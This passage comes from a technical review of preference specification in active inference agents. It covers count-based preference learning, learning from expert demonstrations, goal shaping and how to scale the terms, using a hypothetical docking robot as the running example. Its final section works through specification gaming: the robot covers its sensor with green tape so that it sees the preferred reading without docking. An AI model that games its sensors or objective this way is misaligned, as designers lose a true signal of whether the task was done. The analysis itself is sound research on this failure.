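If the docking robot applied this rule to its preferences, with ν at 0.1 and flat starting counts of one, it would abandon a long-standing preference for staying after about three green lights in a row instead of 34. But three lights that came up by chance could overturn a useful preference just as easily.

The rule becomes more helpful if the starting counts contain the designer's goal, for example 19 for green and 1 for red. Each trial adds one count, and a tenth of the counts accumulated from experience decays, so experience can never add more than ten counts in total. Even if every light were red, the preference for green could not fall below 19/30, or 0.63, and the robot would still favour its charger. Without decay, a hundred trials of staying would reduce the preference to about 0.38. Both studies by Sajid's group began with flat counts,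 so they provide no evidence on how an agent would behave if its starting counts contained a goal.

Recent work has done little to test these options. Torresan and colleagues name Dirichlet learning of preferences as a question for future research. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) tests an agent whose preferences over bodily outcomes, such as hunger and thirst, change by a rule set in advance rather than by counting. On the original layouts of the simulated environment, the rule improved survival where the unmodified agent struggled and reduced it where that agent already coped. It did not help on further layouts chosen to be difficult. So even a designer who sets the rule for changing preferences may be unable to predict whether it will help.

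The preference rule in that study also changed the likelihood model the agent learned, although the learning rule does not use preferences. This is probably because an agent with different preferences visits different states and so learns from different data. If the preferences themselves came from counting, the effect would be circular. A robot that preferred red lights would stay away from the charger and so have little chance to learn about it.

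The main limitation, which Sajid and colleagues acknowledge, is that without a specified reward the designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They therefore advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles, and write that precise preferences would have to come from supervision in those cases. A supervisor could still use the same counts, but would choose which experience goes into them, for example by having an expert dock the robot.

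## Learning preferences from demonstrations and human choices

An expert can show what the designer wants by docking the robot by hand, without filling in a preference table or writing a reward function. An algorithm then has to infer the preference from the recording. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. Usually many functions fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good and so is compatible with any behaviour.

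Active inference researchers have mostly avoided this search by having the agent prefer whatever a successful expert experienced. This makes preferences easy to learn, even from camera images, but it can misrepresent what the expert wanted.

### Preferring what the expert would see next

Early active inference agents with neural networks often had one preference for the whole task, such as a Gaussian centred on the goal position. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, call this a global preference and argue that it misleads an agent that must first move away from the goal to reach it. Their example is the hill-climbing car, where the latent goal used by Çatal and colleagues had the same problem.

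One method splits recordings of an expert into pairs of successive observations. A neural network learns from these pairs to predict the next observation from the current one, and its prediction serves as the preference C(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ). This step doesn't require a record of the expert's actions. In the mountain car task, for example, if an expert at the bottom of the valley would next see the car a little further back, the agent prefers to see that too.

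Every step then earns a reward:

reward = ln C(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ) + ln q(sₜ₊₁ | oₜ₊₁) − ln p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The first term is the log preference, and the other two give the information gain on average. Shin and colleagues show that the expected free energy of an action a then satisfies

G(sₜ, a) = E( −reward + min G(sₜ₊₁, a′) )

where the minimum is over the next action a′. Apart from the reversed sign, this is the equation that defines the value of an action under the best policy in reinforcement learning. Negative expected free energy can therefore serve as a value function. A standard method such as Q-learning can estimate it from experience, so the agent need not score every possible sequence of actions. As in sophisticated inference, the agent picks each later action after seeing the result of the earlier one. (The published pseudocode selects the action with the largest G, but the derivation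 calls for the smallest.)

Shin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: driving a car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-part pendulum called Acrobot. They trained the preference network on 5,000 pairs of observations from trained reinforcement learning agents and averaged the results over 50 runs. With a global preference, the agent learned little on the car task and learned more slowly on the cart task than with the expert's preference. They did not try a global preference on Acrobot because it was unclear how to define one.

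Leaving out the method's information terms made no significant difference. On the cart task, the agent even learned faster without them at first, probably because its model was still too poor to estimate information gain. The agent did better on the car and pendulum tasks when it also learned its values and its model from the expert's recorded steps, so the demonstrations helped as training data as well as by supplying the preference.

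The method did better on the car and the cart than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, another way of inferring rewards. The latter requires a table of states, which grew too large for the pendulum. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions, did about as well as Shin and colleagues' method on the car and better on the cart. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple environments, that training was unstable, and that performance depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

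The observations in these tasks are a few numbers. Predicting the expert's next camera image instead would have the same problems as goal images, because successive frames are nearly identical. If the expert moves the docking robot one pixel per step in the overhead picture, an agent that stands still receives a penalty of only 5 nats for not matching the expert's next frame, the same as for a brightness change of 0.05.

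### Learning preferred latent states from success and failure

The agent in *R-AIF* (robust active inference; Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) learns preferences over latent states instead of comparing images. It controls simulated robot arms from camera images. Its reward is sparse, changing only when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that starts with random movements may never get there, so it has little to learn from. A single stored goal image would not work because the goal varies between episodes.

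Nguyen and colleagues give their agent a preference model alongside its generative model (the world model). Both networks encode images, but the preference model predicts the next preferred state without being given an action. The researchers train it first on a few expert demonstrations and then on the agent's own episodes as well.

After each episode, every step gets a preference rate ρ, which is positive if the agent succeeded and negative if it failed. The rate is largest in size at the goal, or at the end of a failed episode, and decays backwards from there. The preference model then minimises

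loss = [ρ > 0] × KL( q(s | o) ‖ p(s | previous s) ) − ρ × similarity

The bracket is 1 when ρ is positive and 0 otherwise. The similarity is between the preference model's state and the world model's state for the same image. On successful steps, training brings the two states together and improves the prediction of the next preferred state. On failed steps, it only pushes the two states apart.

When the R-AIF agent plans, it predicts future states and scores each by its predicted reward plus its similarity to the preferred state, minus information gain. Standard expected free energy favours information gain, but R-AIF penalises it so that the agent keeps to actions whose results it can predict. Small bonuses for varied actions and uncertain next states provide some exploration. The world model's decoder can turn a preferred state into an image, so a person can check what the agent is aiming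 for at each step.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded about 22 expert episodes for the hill-climbing car, 6 for each of 13 tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and 40 for each of two tasks from Robosuite, another set of simulated robot tasks. The agents then trained for 1 million steps on the car, 3 million on the Meta-World tasks and 5 million on the Robosuite tasks. The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over four runs. DreamerV3 is a later version of the reinforcement learning agent that failed the arm task with changing backgrounds.

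| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 | Better of two other active inference agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Pull a handle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pull a lever | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Slide a plate | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Push an object | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Soccer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pick and place | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Open a door (Robosuite) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lift a block (Robosuite) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

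R-AIF and DreamerV3 both scored 1.0 on six of the remaining tasks and 0.0 on the last, which was to take an object apart. The expert itself struggled with the pushing task, so R-AIF did more there than repeat good examples.

The largest differences are in the Robosuite tasks, where DreamerV3 never succeeded. The description of the experiment suggests that only R-AIF had the demonstrations. If so, much of its advantage may come simply from having seen the goal. A fairer test of learned preferences would give every agent the same demonstrations.

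### Preference regret with five demonstrations

Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret*, gave every agent the same five demonstrations of each task. They wanted to avoid cascading errors, a common weakness of behavioural cloning. A small mistake takes a cloned robot to a situation the expert never encountered, where it makes a larger mistake, and so on. Their agent, MYOE ("master your own expertise"), learns from its own successes as well as the expert's.

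MYOE's model has two latent states at each step, a world state and a preference state. It predicts the world state from the previous world state and the agent's action. It predicts the preference state from the previous preference state, the goal and a memory of earlier steps. Repeating the preference prediction produces a sequence of preferred states that leads towards the goal. The agent compares this sequence with the states it expects its own actions to produce.

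To train the preference states, Nguyen and colleagues use a mask m, which is 1 for steps in a successful trajectory and 0 for all others:

loss = m × ( KL( q(s_pref | o) ‖ p(s_pref | previous s_pref, goal) ) + distance( s_pref, s_world ) )

The first term makes preferred states predictable from the goal and the previous preferred state. The second keeps preferred states close to the world states that occurred on successful runs. Failed runs have a mask of zero, so the model learns how the world works from them, but they don't affect its preferences. R-AIF, by contrast, also learns what to avoid from failed runs.

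The goal can be an instruction in words, a goal image, a target state, or a vector that the agent learns during training. In the experiments, only the kitchen tasks came with instructions in words. The model encodes whatever is available into a single goal vector, which is an input to the prediction of the next preferred state and also sets the weights of several alternative predictions. It needs alternatives because different routes can lead to the same goal. If the docking robot can pass a box on the left or on the right, a single prediction might be the average of the two routes, which runs into the box. However, MYOE blends its alternatives into one state, so it avoids the box only if most of the weight goes to one side.

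The preferred sequence enters the agent's score through the preference regret, the predicted reward in the preferred state minus the predicted reward in the state the agent expects to reach:

score = r_expected − ( r_preferred − r_expected ) + α × entropy

The last term is a very small bonus for uncertain future states. Suppose the docking robot predicts a reward of 0.9 for the preferred state, 0.8 after "go" and 0.1 after "stay". The regrets are 0.1 and 0.8, and subtracting each from its action's reward gives scores of 0.7 and −0.7 before the bonus. If the demonstrations are poor and the agent finds a better state, the regret becomes negative and raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this lets the agent follow a good expert without being limited by a bad one.

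The regret may contribute less to this than you might expect from its name. "Go" leads by 1.4, twice the difference in expected reward, and the lead would be the same if we replaced 0.9 with any other number. The model predicts the preferred states without using the agent's actions, so their rewards can depend on those actions only through the model's memory. Apart from that effect, subtracting these rewards lowers every action's score by the same amount. The preferred states are also an input to the network that chooses actions, and a separate training term rewards copying the expert's actions. The experiments did not include MYOE without the regret, so they cannot separate these influences.

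The simulated experiments covered 32 tasks with sparse rewards: 4 in a kitchen, 26 from Meta-World and 2 from Robosuite. To provoke cascading errors, Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions in the kitchen and changed the goal in every episode of the other tasks. Each agent had about 12 million parameters and trained for a million steps. The table compares success rates over 100 later episodes, averaged over four runs. The cloning agent in the last column also learns from its own successes and did best on average among three agents of this kind.

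| Task | MYOE | DreamerV3 with cloning | Cloning with own successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Light switch | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Lift a block | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Reach a position | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Soccer | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Insert a peg from the side | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
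| Average of all 32 tasks | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Two other agents combined PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with cloning or with adversarial imitation, which trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. They averaged 0.07 and 0.10. Nguyen and colleagues attribute MYOE's weakness on tasks such as soccer to objects that occupy few pixels, the same problem as with the charger's light.

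They also trained two real robot arms for 125 episodes each, with five demonstrations of ten steps. Some of the demonstrations were deliberately poor, with the arm shaking before it picked up a block. MYOE picked up the block in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 78 to 81 per cent for the other three agents. In a reaching task it succeeded 34 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for PPO with cloning. That difference could easily be due to chance, since there were four runs and both agents had a standard deviation of 11 points.

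R-AIF and MYOE both receive a reward when they reach the goal, so the designer needs a way to detect success. Their demonstrations mainly supply the intermediate steps. Only the method of Shin and colleagues learns its whole objective from the expert, so it depends most on interpreting the expert's behavior correctly.

### What a demonstration leaves undetermined

A record of an expert's behaviour reflects both what the expert wanted and what the expert achieved. If the expert always chooses "go", the light turns green 76 per cent of the time, because neither the manoeuvre nor the light is perfectly reliable. An agent that copies these frequencies will have a preference of 0.76 for green, even if the expert wanted green every time. With this same preference, the robot earlier rated its fallible manoeuvre above a flawless one.

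Inferring the preference from the demonstrator's choices instead of the outcomes avoids this error. If the demonstrator follows the softmax rule and has the same model as the robot, then

ln( P(go) / P(stay) ) = γ × ( 0.49 × c + 0.091 )

Here c is the log preference for green minus that for red, 0.49 is the difference in the chance of a green light between the two policies, and 0.091 is the difference in information gain. Suppose the demonstrator drives to the charger 82 per cent of the time, which makes the left side 1.52. A precision γ of 1 then gives a preference for green of 0.95, and a precision of 2 gives 0.80. At a precision of about 17, the preference is 0.5, so the demonstrator doesn't care which colour appears and drives to the charger only because the light is more informative there. At higher precisions, the demonstrator would slightly prefer red but would drive there anyway for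 the information.

Recording the same choice more times does not help, because it only measures the 82 per cent more accurately. There is still one equation with two unknowns, even though we have assumed that we know the demonstrator's beliefs. If those beliefs can be wrong, even more explanations are possible.

| What the demonstrator wants | Belief about the light | Preference | Precision | Chance of "go" |
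|---|---|---|---|---|
| A green light | Mostly green when docked | Green, 0.95 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A clear reading | Mostly green when docked | None | 17 | 0.82 |
| A red light | Mostly red when docked | Red, 0.95 | 1 | 0.82 |

The third demonstrator has "red" and "green" exchanged in both its beliefs and its preference, so it drives to the charger expecting red, and all the scores stay the same. An agent that copied the frequencies of the lights would learn a preference of 0.67 for green from any of the three demonstrators. That preference would be too weak for the first demonstrator and wrong for the other two, since the second acted out of curiosity and the third prefers red.

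Shin and colleagues' approach to inverse reinforcement learning gives a single answer only because it assumes that the expert wants what the expert sees next. They write that the approach frees inverse reinforcement learning from being ill-posed, but they do not test the assumption about what the expert wants. Their experiments, like those in the R-AIF and MYOE studies, measure how well the agent performs a task whose goal the researchers already know, not whether the agent has recovered the demonstrator's preferences.

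A designer can often resolve the ambiguity by offering the person other choices. The robot's cautious approach from earlier docks only half the time but gives a close view of the light. If the only options were this approach and "go", the demonstrator who wants a clear reading would choose the cautious approach 99 per cent of the time, and the one who wants a green light would choose it 39 per cent of the time. The designer could identify the third demonstrator by explaining how the light works. That demonstrator would then go to the charger only 21 per cent of the time, while the other two would not change their behaviour.

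It can also help to keep recording after the robot docks. Someone who only wanted to read the light has less reason to stay there once they can read it clearly, but someone who wants the battery charged will leave the robot docked.

### Inferring the demonstrator's beliefs as well

An active inference agent's model represents beliefs and preferences separately. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) compares this with David Hume and Donald Davidson's view that an action results from a belief together with a desire. According to the paper, when such an agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause is a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a mistaken assumption in its model, because its decision rule, minimising expected free energy, is always the same. This helps a designer who can inspect the agent's tables, but someone who only watches a demonstrator sees the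 combined effect of beliefs, preferences and assumptions. A human demonstrator also may not follow that decision rule.

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), by Lancelot Da Costa and co-authors, proposes that artificial agents infer people's preferences through theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else believes and wants. An aligned agent would then choose actions that comply with the inferred preferences. The paper uses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an illustration and offers a way of thinking about alignment rather than a specific solution.

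Such an agent would need to learn the structure of its world, including which things in it are agents. The paper suggests giving it core knowledge, meaning prior knowledge that holds in any world the agent might encounter. It notes that human infants have at least seven systems of core knowledge, including ones for objects, places, agents and other people's mental states. One example of core knowledge is that objects cannot interact at a distance but agents can, so if two things appear to do so, at least one must be an agent.

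Under this proposal, the docking robot would estimate both the demonstrator's preference and their beliefs about the light. It could then consider that the demonstrator had confused the colours, which no method that copies outcomes can do. The behaviour would still fit all three explanations equally well, so the robot's conclusion would depend on its prior assumptions about people, such as that they usually know what a charger's light means and usually want batteries charged. These assumptions are reasonable, but they include claims about what people want, and the designer still has to supply them.

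The paper also recommends interpretable models, and suggests building them from layers of small state-space models instead of large neural networks. A designer could then read the preference the agent has attributed to the demonstrator and correct it before the agent acts on it. R-AIF's decoded pictures allow a limited version of this check. A picture of the robot at the charger under a green light shows the state the agent will aim for, but it looks the same whether the demonstrator wanted to charge the battery or only to read the light.

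## Setting the strength, spread and timing of a preference

Whether the preferences come from a preference table, an encoded goal, a reward or a set of demonstrations, the designer still has to decide how sharply the preference distribution favours the best outcome, whether it changes from one time step to the next, and how much weight it gets relative to the value of information. Changing only these settings can turn an agent that always reaches its goal into one that often misses it.

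### Soft and hard goals, with and without intermediate steps

Torresan and colleagues compared four kinds of agent in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Every agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right corner. It always observes which tile it is on, but it has to learn what its moves do, and it keeps no record of the moves it makes. Because the agent sees its state directly, ambiguity is zero, so the expected free energy consists of the risk over tiles and a novelty term for learning the transition table. An episode has five time steps, which allows four moves and 256 policies. Six of these policies reach the goal, by moving right twice and down twice in any order.

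The agents differ only in their preferences. A hard goal puts almost all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it over the tiles according to their distance from the target. Half the agents use a single distribution for every time step. The other half use goal shaping, with a separate distribution for each time step, centred on the tile where the agent should be by then. Goal shaping prescribes one of the six routes. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes.

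| | Soft goal | Hard goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal shaping | Learned by about episode 17, with occasional failures afterwards | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth |
| One fixed distribution | Slower, with a sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60 per cent success in most episodes | Similar, with a smaller drop |

Without shaping, the agents with soft goals spent 15 per cent of their time on the goal tile and those with hard goals 14.2 per cent. The shortest route reaches the tile on the last of the five steps, so an agent that always succeeded would spend 20 per cent of its time there. The two figures therefore correspond to success in about 75 and 71 per cent of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, this difference is too small to recommend soft goals.

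The agents without shaping learned more about the grid. They discovered all six routes and their transition tables were more accurate, whereas the agents with shaping settled on one route and repeated it. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the wider knowledge would help if a path were blocked, but they did not test this. Goal shaping also requires someone to know a good route beforehand. If nobody can write one down, demonstrations can supply it. R-AIF and MYOE use demonstrations to learn sequences of preferred states, which is a form of goal shaping.

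### Why an untried policy can score better than a successful one

The failures without shaping occurred because, during training, some policies that do not lead to the goal came to have a lower risk than the six that do. The agent had rarely tried these policies and did not know where they led.

Suppose the goal tile has a preference of 0.92 at every step and each of the other eight tiles has 0.01. A known route that reaches the goal on the last of four steps spends three steps on other tiles, each of which adds −ln 0.01, or 4.605 nats, to its risk. The step on the goal tile adds 0.083, so the total is 13.90 nats, an average of 3.47 per step. If the agent can't predict where a policy leads, it gives every tile a probability of one ninth at every step. The expected negative log preference is then 4.10 nats per step, which is worse than the known route's average, but risk subtracts the entropy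 of the prediction, which is ln 9, or 2.20 nats. This leaves 1.91 nats per step and 7.62 in total. The agent therefore rates a policy whose outcome it can't predict more than 6 nats better than one it predicts will reach the goal.

The same calculation for all four kinds of preference shows when this happens. Here, the soft preferences fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each tile away from the target, and the shaped preferences follow the route right twice and then down twice.

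| Preference | Risk of the known route | Risk of the unknown policy | Unknown policy, log preference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, fixed | 13.90 | 7.62 | 16.41 |
| Soft, fixed | 9.26 | 2.47 | 11.26 |
| Soft, with shaping | 3.55 | 2.09 | 10.88 |
| Hard, with shaping | 0.33 | 7.62 | 16.41 |

Only a hard goal with shaping gives the successful route the lower risk. This fits the experiment, where only agents with hard goals and shaping clearly identified a successful policy as the most probable. Soft goals with shaping fail because an agent that moves predictably is on a single tile at each step, so it can never match a distribution spread over several. In the experiment, the risks of all policies for agents with soft goals and shaping converged to between 2 and 4, with no clear difference between successful and failed policies.

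Torresan and colleagues propose soft goals to limit the problem for agents without shaping. The table does not support this, since the unknown policy leads by 6.8 nats with the soft goal and 6.3 with the hard one. However, the table covers only one particular soft preference and an agent that knows nothing about the grid, and an agent that knows part of the grid may behave differently.

Two features of these agents kept them from failing more often. Their policy probabilities include the term for how well a policy fits the observations, which penalises policies with very uncertain results. More importantly, the agents add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same move. All six successful policies begin with a move right or down, so their combined probability could exceed that of a single failing policy that scored better than any of them.

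The attraction also fades once the agent tries the policy. If it learns that the policy never reaches the goal, the entropy disappears and the risk rises to 18.42. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the novelty term. In individual agents, the effect showed up as repeated rises in the probability of wrong moves, occasionally large enough to cause a failure.

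### Matching a distribution or maximising a score

The order reverses if the agent counts only the expected negative log preference, which is 13.90 for the known route and 16.41 for the unknown policy. An agent that scores policies this way maximises the probability of the best outcomes, whereas a risk-minimising agent tries to match the whole preferred distribution. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* calls maximising "cross-entropy planning" and matching "risk-minimising planning". Their objectives differ by an entropy term for the next state.

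When the agent observes its state directly, the entropy of the predicted state equals the information the agent will gain by seeing where it ends up. The preference for unknown policies is therefore a kind of curiosity. But entropy does not distinguish between outcomes the agent has yet to learn about and outcomes that are random. Suppose a policy took the agent over ice that moved it to a random tile at every step. The policy's risk would stay at 7.62 however often the agent tried it, and the agent would keep preferring it to the safe route. The novelty term does distinguish the two cases, because it shrinks to zero as the agent learns the odds.

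A sharper preference brings matching closer to maximising, as the theorem about an infinite β implies, but the preference may have to be extremely sharp. With a fixed hard goal, the known route scores better than the unknown policy only if the goal tile is about 7.4 million times as probable as each other tile. This requires a preference of 0.999999, so 0.92 is far too soft, although it looks hard. At 0.999999, each step away from the goal carries a penalty of almost 16 nats, so the agent would hardly ever accept a delay to learn something. With goal shaping, a preference of 0.60 for the right tile at each step is enough.

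### Applying the preference only at the end

A fixed preference applies at every step, so it penalises an agent for arriving late. Suppose the docking robot, with its 0.95 preference for green, could look round for one step before docking but would see a red light during that step. The penalty for the delay is 2.944 nats. A look that settles a single yes-or-no question provides at most 0.693 nats of information, so the robot would look first only if its preference for green were below two thirds.

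A designer can avoid this penalty by applying the preference only to the last step. Nuijten and colleagues did so in a T-shaped maze where the agent must take a detour to see a cue. At the last step, their log-preference is 2 for the correct arm and 0 for the other four locations, which gives the correct arm a probability of 0.65. Preferences at the earlier steps are flat. Over 200 episodes, the agent with information terms in its objective always visited the cue and chose the correct arm. Two versions without these terms never visited the cue and succeeded in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes, which is no better than guessing. A fairly soft preference was enough because the detour carried no penalty.

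An agent with a preference only at the last step has no reason to hurry, and it gets no guidance if the goal is beyond its planning horizon. A flat preference also favours uncertainty if the agent matches distributions, because total uncertainty matches it perfectly. In the grid of nine tiles, applying the 0.92 preference only at the last step gives the known route a risk of 6.68 and the unknown policy a risk of 1.91, which is still lower.

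### What an agent loses without each term

The relative weight of preference and information matters only if the task rewards information. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* tested this by building up the expected free energy in stages. The simplest agent performs ordinary inference with preferences added to its model, which can lead to wishful planning. Correcting this gives an agent that maximises expected log preference. Adding the entropy of the next state makes the agent match the preference distribution. The full agent also accounts for ambiguity and novelty. An older scheme, included for comparison, responds to ambiguity but not to novelty.

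In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid of 16 cells with two hidden holes. A scan takes one step and makes all later sensor readings almost perfectly clear. In RockSample, three rocks are each good or bad with equal probability. Collecting a good rock earns 2 points, collecting a bad one loses 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. Checking a rock from a distance gives the agent one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold on a grid of 25 cells with four pits and a monster. It senses only that a danger is nearby, and a scan makes this sensing more accurate for one step. Each figure below is an average over 1,000 episodes.

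| Terms in the score | Frozen Lake, success (%) | RockSample, points | Wumpus World, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences with ordinary inference | 51.9 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| With the planning correction (maximising) | 54.5 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| With the entropy of the next state (matching) | 50.0 | 1.00 | 24.0 |
| Older scheme, ambiguity without novelty | 95.6 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| All terms | 95.9 | 4.01 | 40.7 |

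The benefit of novelty is clearest in RockSample. Collecting an unchecked rock loses half a point on average, so an agent that places no value on learning which rocks are good walks straight to the exit and earns 1 point. The full agent checks the rocks first and retrieves 98.7 per cent of the good ones, which leaves little room for improvement. A perfect agent would earn about 4 points, since each episode has 1.5 good rocks on average.

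In Frozen Lake, an agent without novelty does as well as the full agent. A scan there improves every later reading, so it lowers the ambiguity of the states that follow. Both agents learned to scan even though their prior over actions made a scan ten times less probable than a move, a difference of 2.30 nats in log probability.

The 24 per cent in Wumpus World for the version that adds only the next state's entropy calls for more caution, because in separate convergence tests the calculation for this version converged in at most 40 per cent of runs there. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* also says, in its conference proceedings abstract, that the entropy term leads the agent to gather information when observations are decisive, but in the table the term does not improve the Frozen Lake result.

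No agent in these tests keeps the information terms and drops only the planning correction, but the earlier experiments by Nuijten and colleagues include one that does. In their DoorKey task, the agent sees only the nine cells around it and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Ordinary inference succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 episodes. The planning correction alone and the information terms alone each raised this to 89 per cent, although the agent with the information terms took about three more steps. The key and door come into view as the agent moves about, so it needs no special action to find them.

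They also tested a maze with random transitions and a cue that uses up a step. The agent with information terms succeeded in all 200 episodes, while the agent with only the planning correction succeeded in 17 per cent. The information terms therefore matter most when the agent must take a separate action to learn something the task depends on. The docking robot might face this situation when a box hides the charger's light.

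### Preferences that only rule outcomes out

Sometimes a designer knows what must not happen but has no favourite among the other outcomes. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, gave an agent such a preference. The agent moves on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store at most 30. All combinations of position and energy are equally preferred, except those with zero energy, which means death and has a preference of only 10⁻⁶. The food comes and goes at random, and the agent must stand on a source to see whether it has any.

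The comparison agent follows the maximum occupancy principle. It has no preferences and tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. It avoids starvation because a dead agent has no actions left to choose from.

The active inference agent had no preference for one place over another, but at high precision it went to one food source and stayed there. The ambiguity term explains much of this behaviour, because the agent's observations about food are certain at a source and completely uncertain elsewhere. When preferences are nearly flat, the other terms in the score determine what the agent does, so a designer who only specifies which outcomes to avoid should expect the agent to acquire a goal in this way.

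A higher precision made the agent survive longer but explore less. At a precision of 0.5, the agent survived for 539 steps on average and usually visited both sources. At 10, it survived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8 per cent of its time at one source. The maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an active inference agent with a similar lifespan. The test used one small world, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more where the uncertainty is less concentrated.

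The size of the penalty for death needed a separate decision. A dead agent stays dead, so the penalty accumulates over all future steps:

cost of death = −ln C(zero energy) / (1 − δ)

With a preference of 10⁻⁶ for death and a discount factor δ of 0.99, the penalty for dying is 1,382 nats. This penalty made the agent so cautious that its actions barely varied when its energy was low. With no penalty, it preferred to starve unless the precision was high, because staying alive adds ambiguity at every step and dying adds none. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote settled on a penalty of 100 nats, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37 for death on a scale where every other state has 1. They chose this value for the behaviour it produced and did not derive it from the preference of 10⁻⁶ in the agent's risk term.

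Giving an outcome a very small preferred probability also deters the agent less than it might seem to. Suppose the docking robot's preference for falling down the stairs is 10⁻⁶. The log preference is then −13.8, so a 1 per cent chance of a fall adds a penalty of only 0.14 nats, less than the 0.191 nats of information that "go" provides. The log preference would have to be −200 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall to add a penalty of 0.2 nats. A designer should enter a value this low directly as a log preference, because software often replaces very small probabilities with a minimum value. The code for *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* uses a minimum of 10⁻³⁰, so a log preference calculated from a probability cannot go below about −69. A preferred probability of exactly zero makes the penalty infinite, but then the agent cannot rank its policies if all of them carry some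 chance of a fall.

### Setting the scale when the terms differ by orders of magnitude

With images, the preference term can be many times larger or smaller than the information term. The photograph of the docked robot produced a penalty of 25 nats for a robot in the wrong place, while finding out whether the robot is docked brings at most 0.693 nats of information, so the robot would ignore information. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction would raise the penalty to 100 nats, although the task is the same. If the designer instead extracts the colour of the light and gives green a preference of 0.95, the preference makes a difference of only 2.944 nats. A latent state the size of Pepper's, with 50 variables of 64 categories each, can yield up to 208 nats of information, so the robot might ignore its charger to seek information.

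Torresan and colleagues leave high-dimensional environments to future work, so the advice here rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The designer should first measure how much each term varies between policies, rather than how large it is. For example, a Gaussian over 4,096 pixels, with a variance of 1 for each pixel, adds 3,764 nats to the negative log preference of every image. Because this large constant is the same for every image, it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses.

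Once the designer knows how much the terms vary, a weight w on the log preference can bring them into proportion:

G(π) = − w × E( ln C(o) ) − information gain

This weight scales any preference the way β scales a reward. To reduce the penalty for a robot in the wrong place from 25 nats to 2.944, the designer would set w to 0.118, which is equivalent to raising the variance of each pixel from 1 to about 8.5. This changes how much the images matter compared with information but not how they rank against each other, so the brighter room, at 5.4 nats, would still have a larger penalty than being in the wrong place.

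The weight w should multiply the log preference, not the whole risk. Risk includes the entropy of the predicted observations, and ambiguity cancels the part of this entropy due to noise only if risk and ambiguity have equal weight. If w multiplies the whole risk and is greater than 1, the agent is drawn to unpredictable images even when they contain no information, such as a screen showing static. If w is less than 1, the agent avoids unpredictable images, even ones it could learn from.

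The precision γ is set last because it multiplies both terms, so it cannot change their ratio. At a γ of 1, a gap of 25 nats makes the better of two policies about 70 billion times as probable as the other, so the choice is practically fixed. A gap of 2.944 nats makes it 19 times as probable.

The designer can then test the result by running the agent once without its preference and once without information gain. If removing a term makes no difference, either its scale is too small or, as in DoorKey, the task does not need it. Running the agent with several values of w can distinguish these cases. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote similarly varied the precision and plotted survival against how widely the agent ranged, so a designer can choose a point on the curve instead of guessing a number. The designer should repeat the measurement after changing the camera's resolution or the size of the latent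 state, because either change can alter one term without altering the other.

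## Testing whether a satisfied preference means the goal was reached

An agent can completely satisfy its preference and still miss the designer's goal, even if the designer set the preference's strength and timing carefully. For example, the docking robot could do this with a piece of tape.

### Taping over the sensor

Suppose the robot has a third policy, "tape", in which it covers its light sensor with green tape. Every reading is then green, but the probability that the robot is docked is 0.1, the same as after "stay". The table shows the expected free energy of each policy in nats, where lower is better.

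| | Go | Stay | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light preferred at 0.95 | 0.567 | 2.100 | 0.051 |
| Docked preferred at 0.95, model knows what tape does | 0.500 | 2.859 | 2.376 |
| Docked preferred at 0.95, model mistakes tape for docking | 0.500 | 2.859 | 0.334 |

If the robot prefers green lights, taping the sensor easily scores best. The robot is certain to see green, so the risk is only −ln 0.95, or 0.051. The ambiguity is zero because a taped sensor gives the same reading in every state.

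If the robot prefers to be docked and its model includes the tape, "go" scores best. Taping still scores better than staying, because it removes 0.483 nats of ambiguity without changing the chance of being docked. If a box blocked the charger, this robot would probably tape its sensor too.

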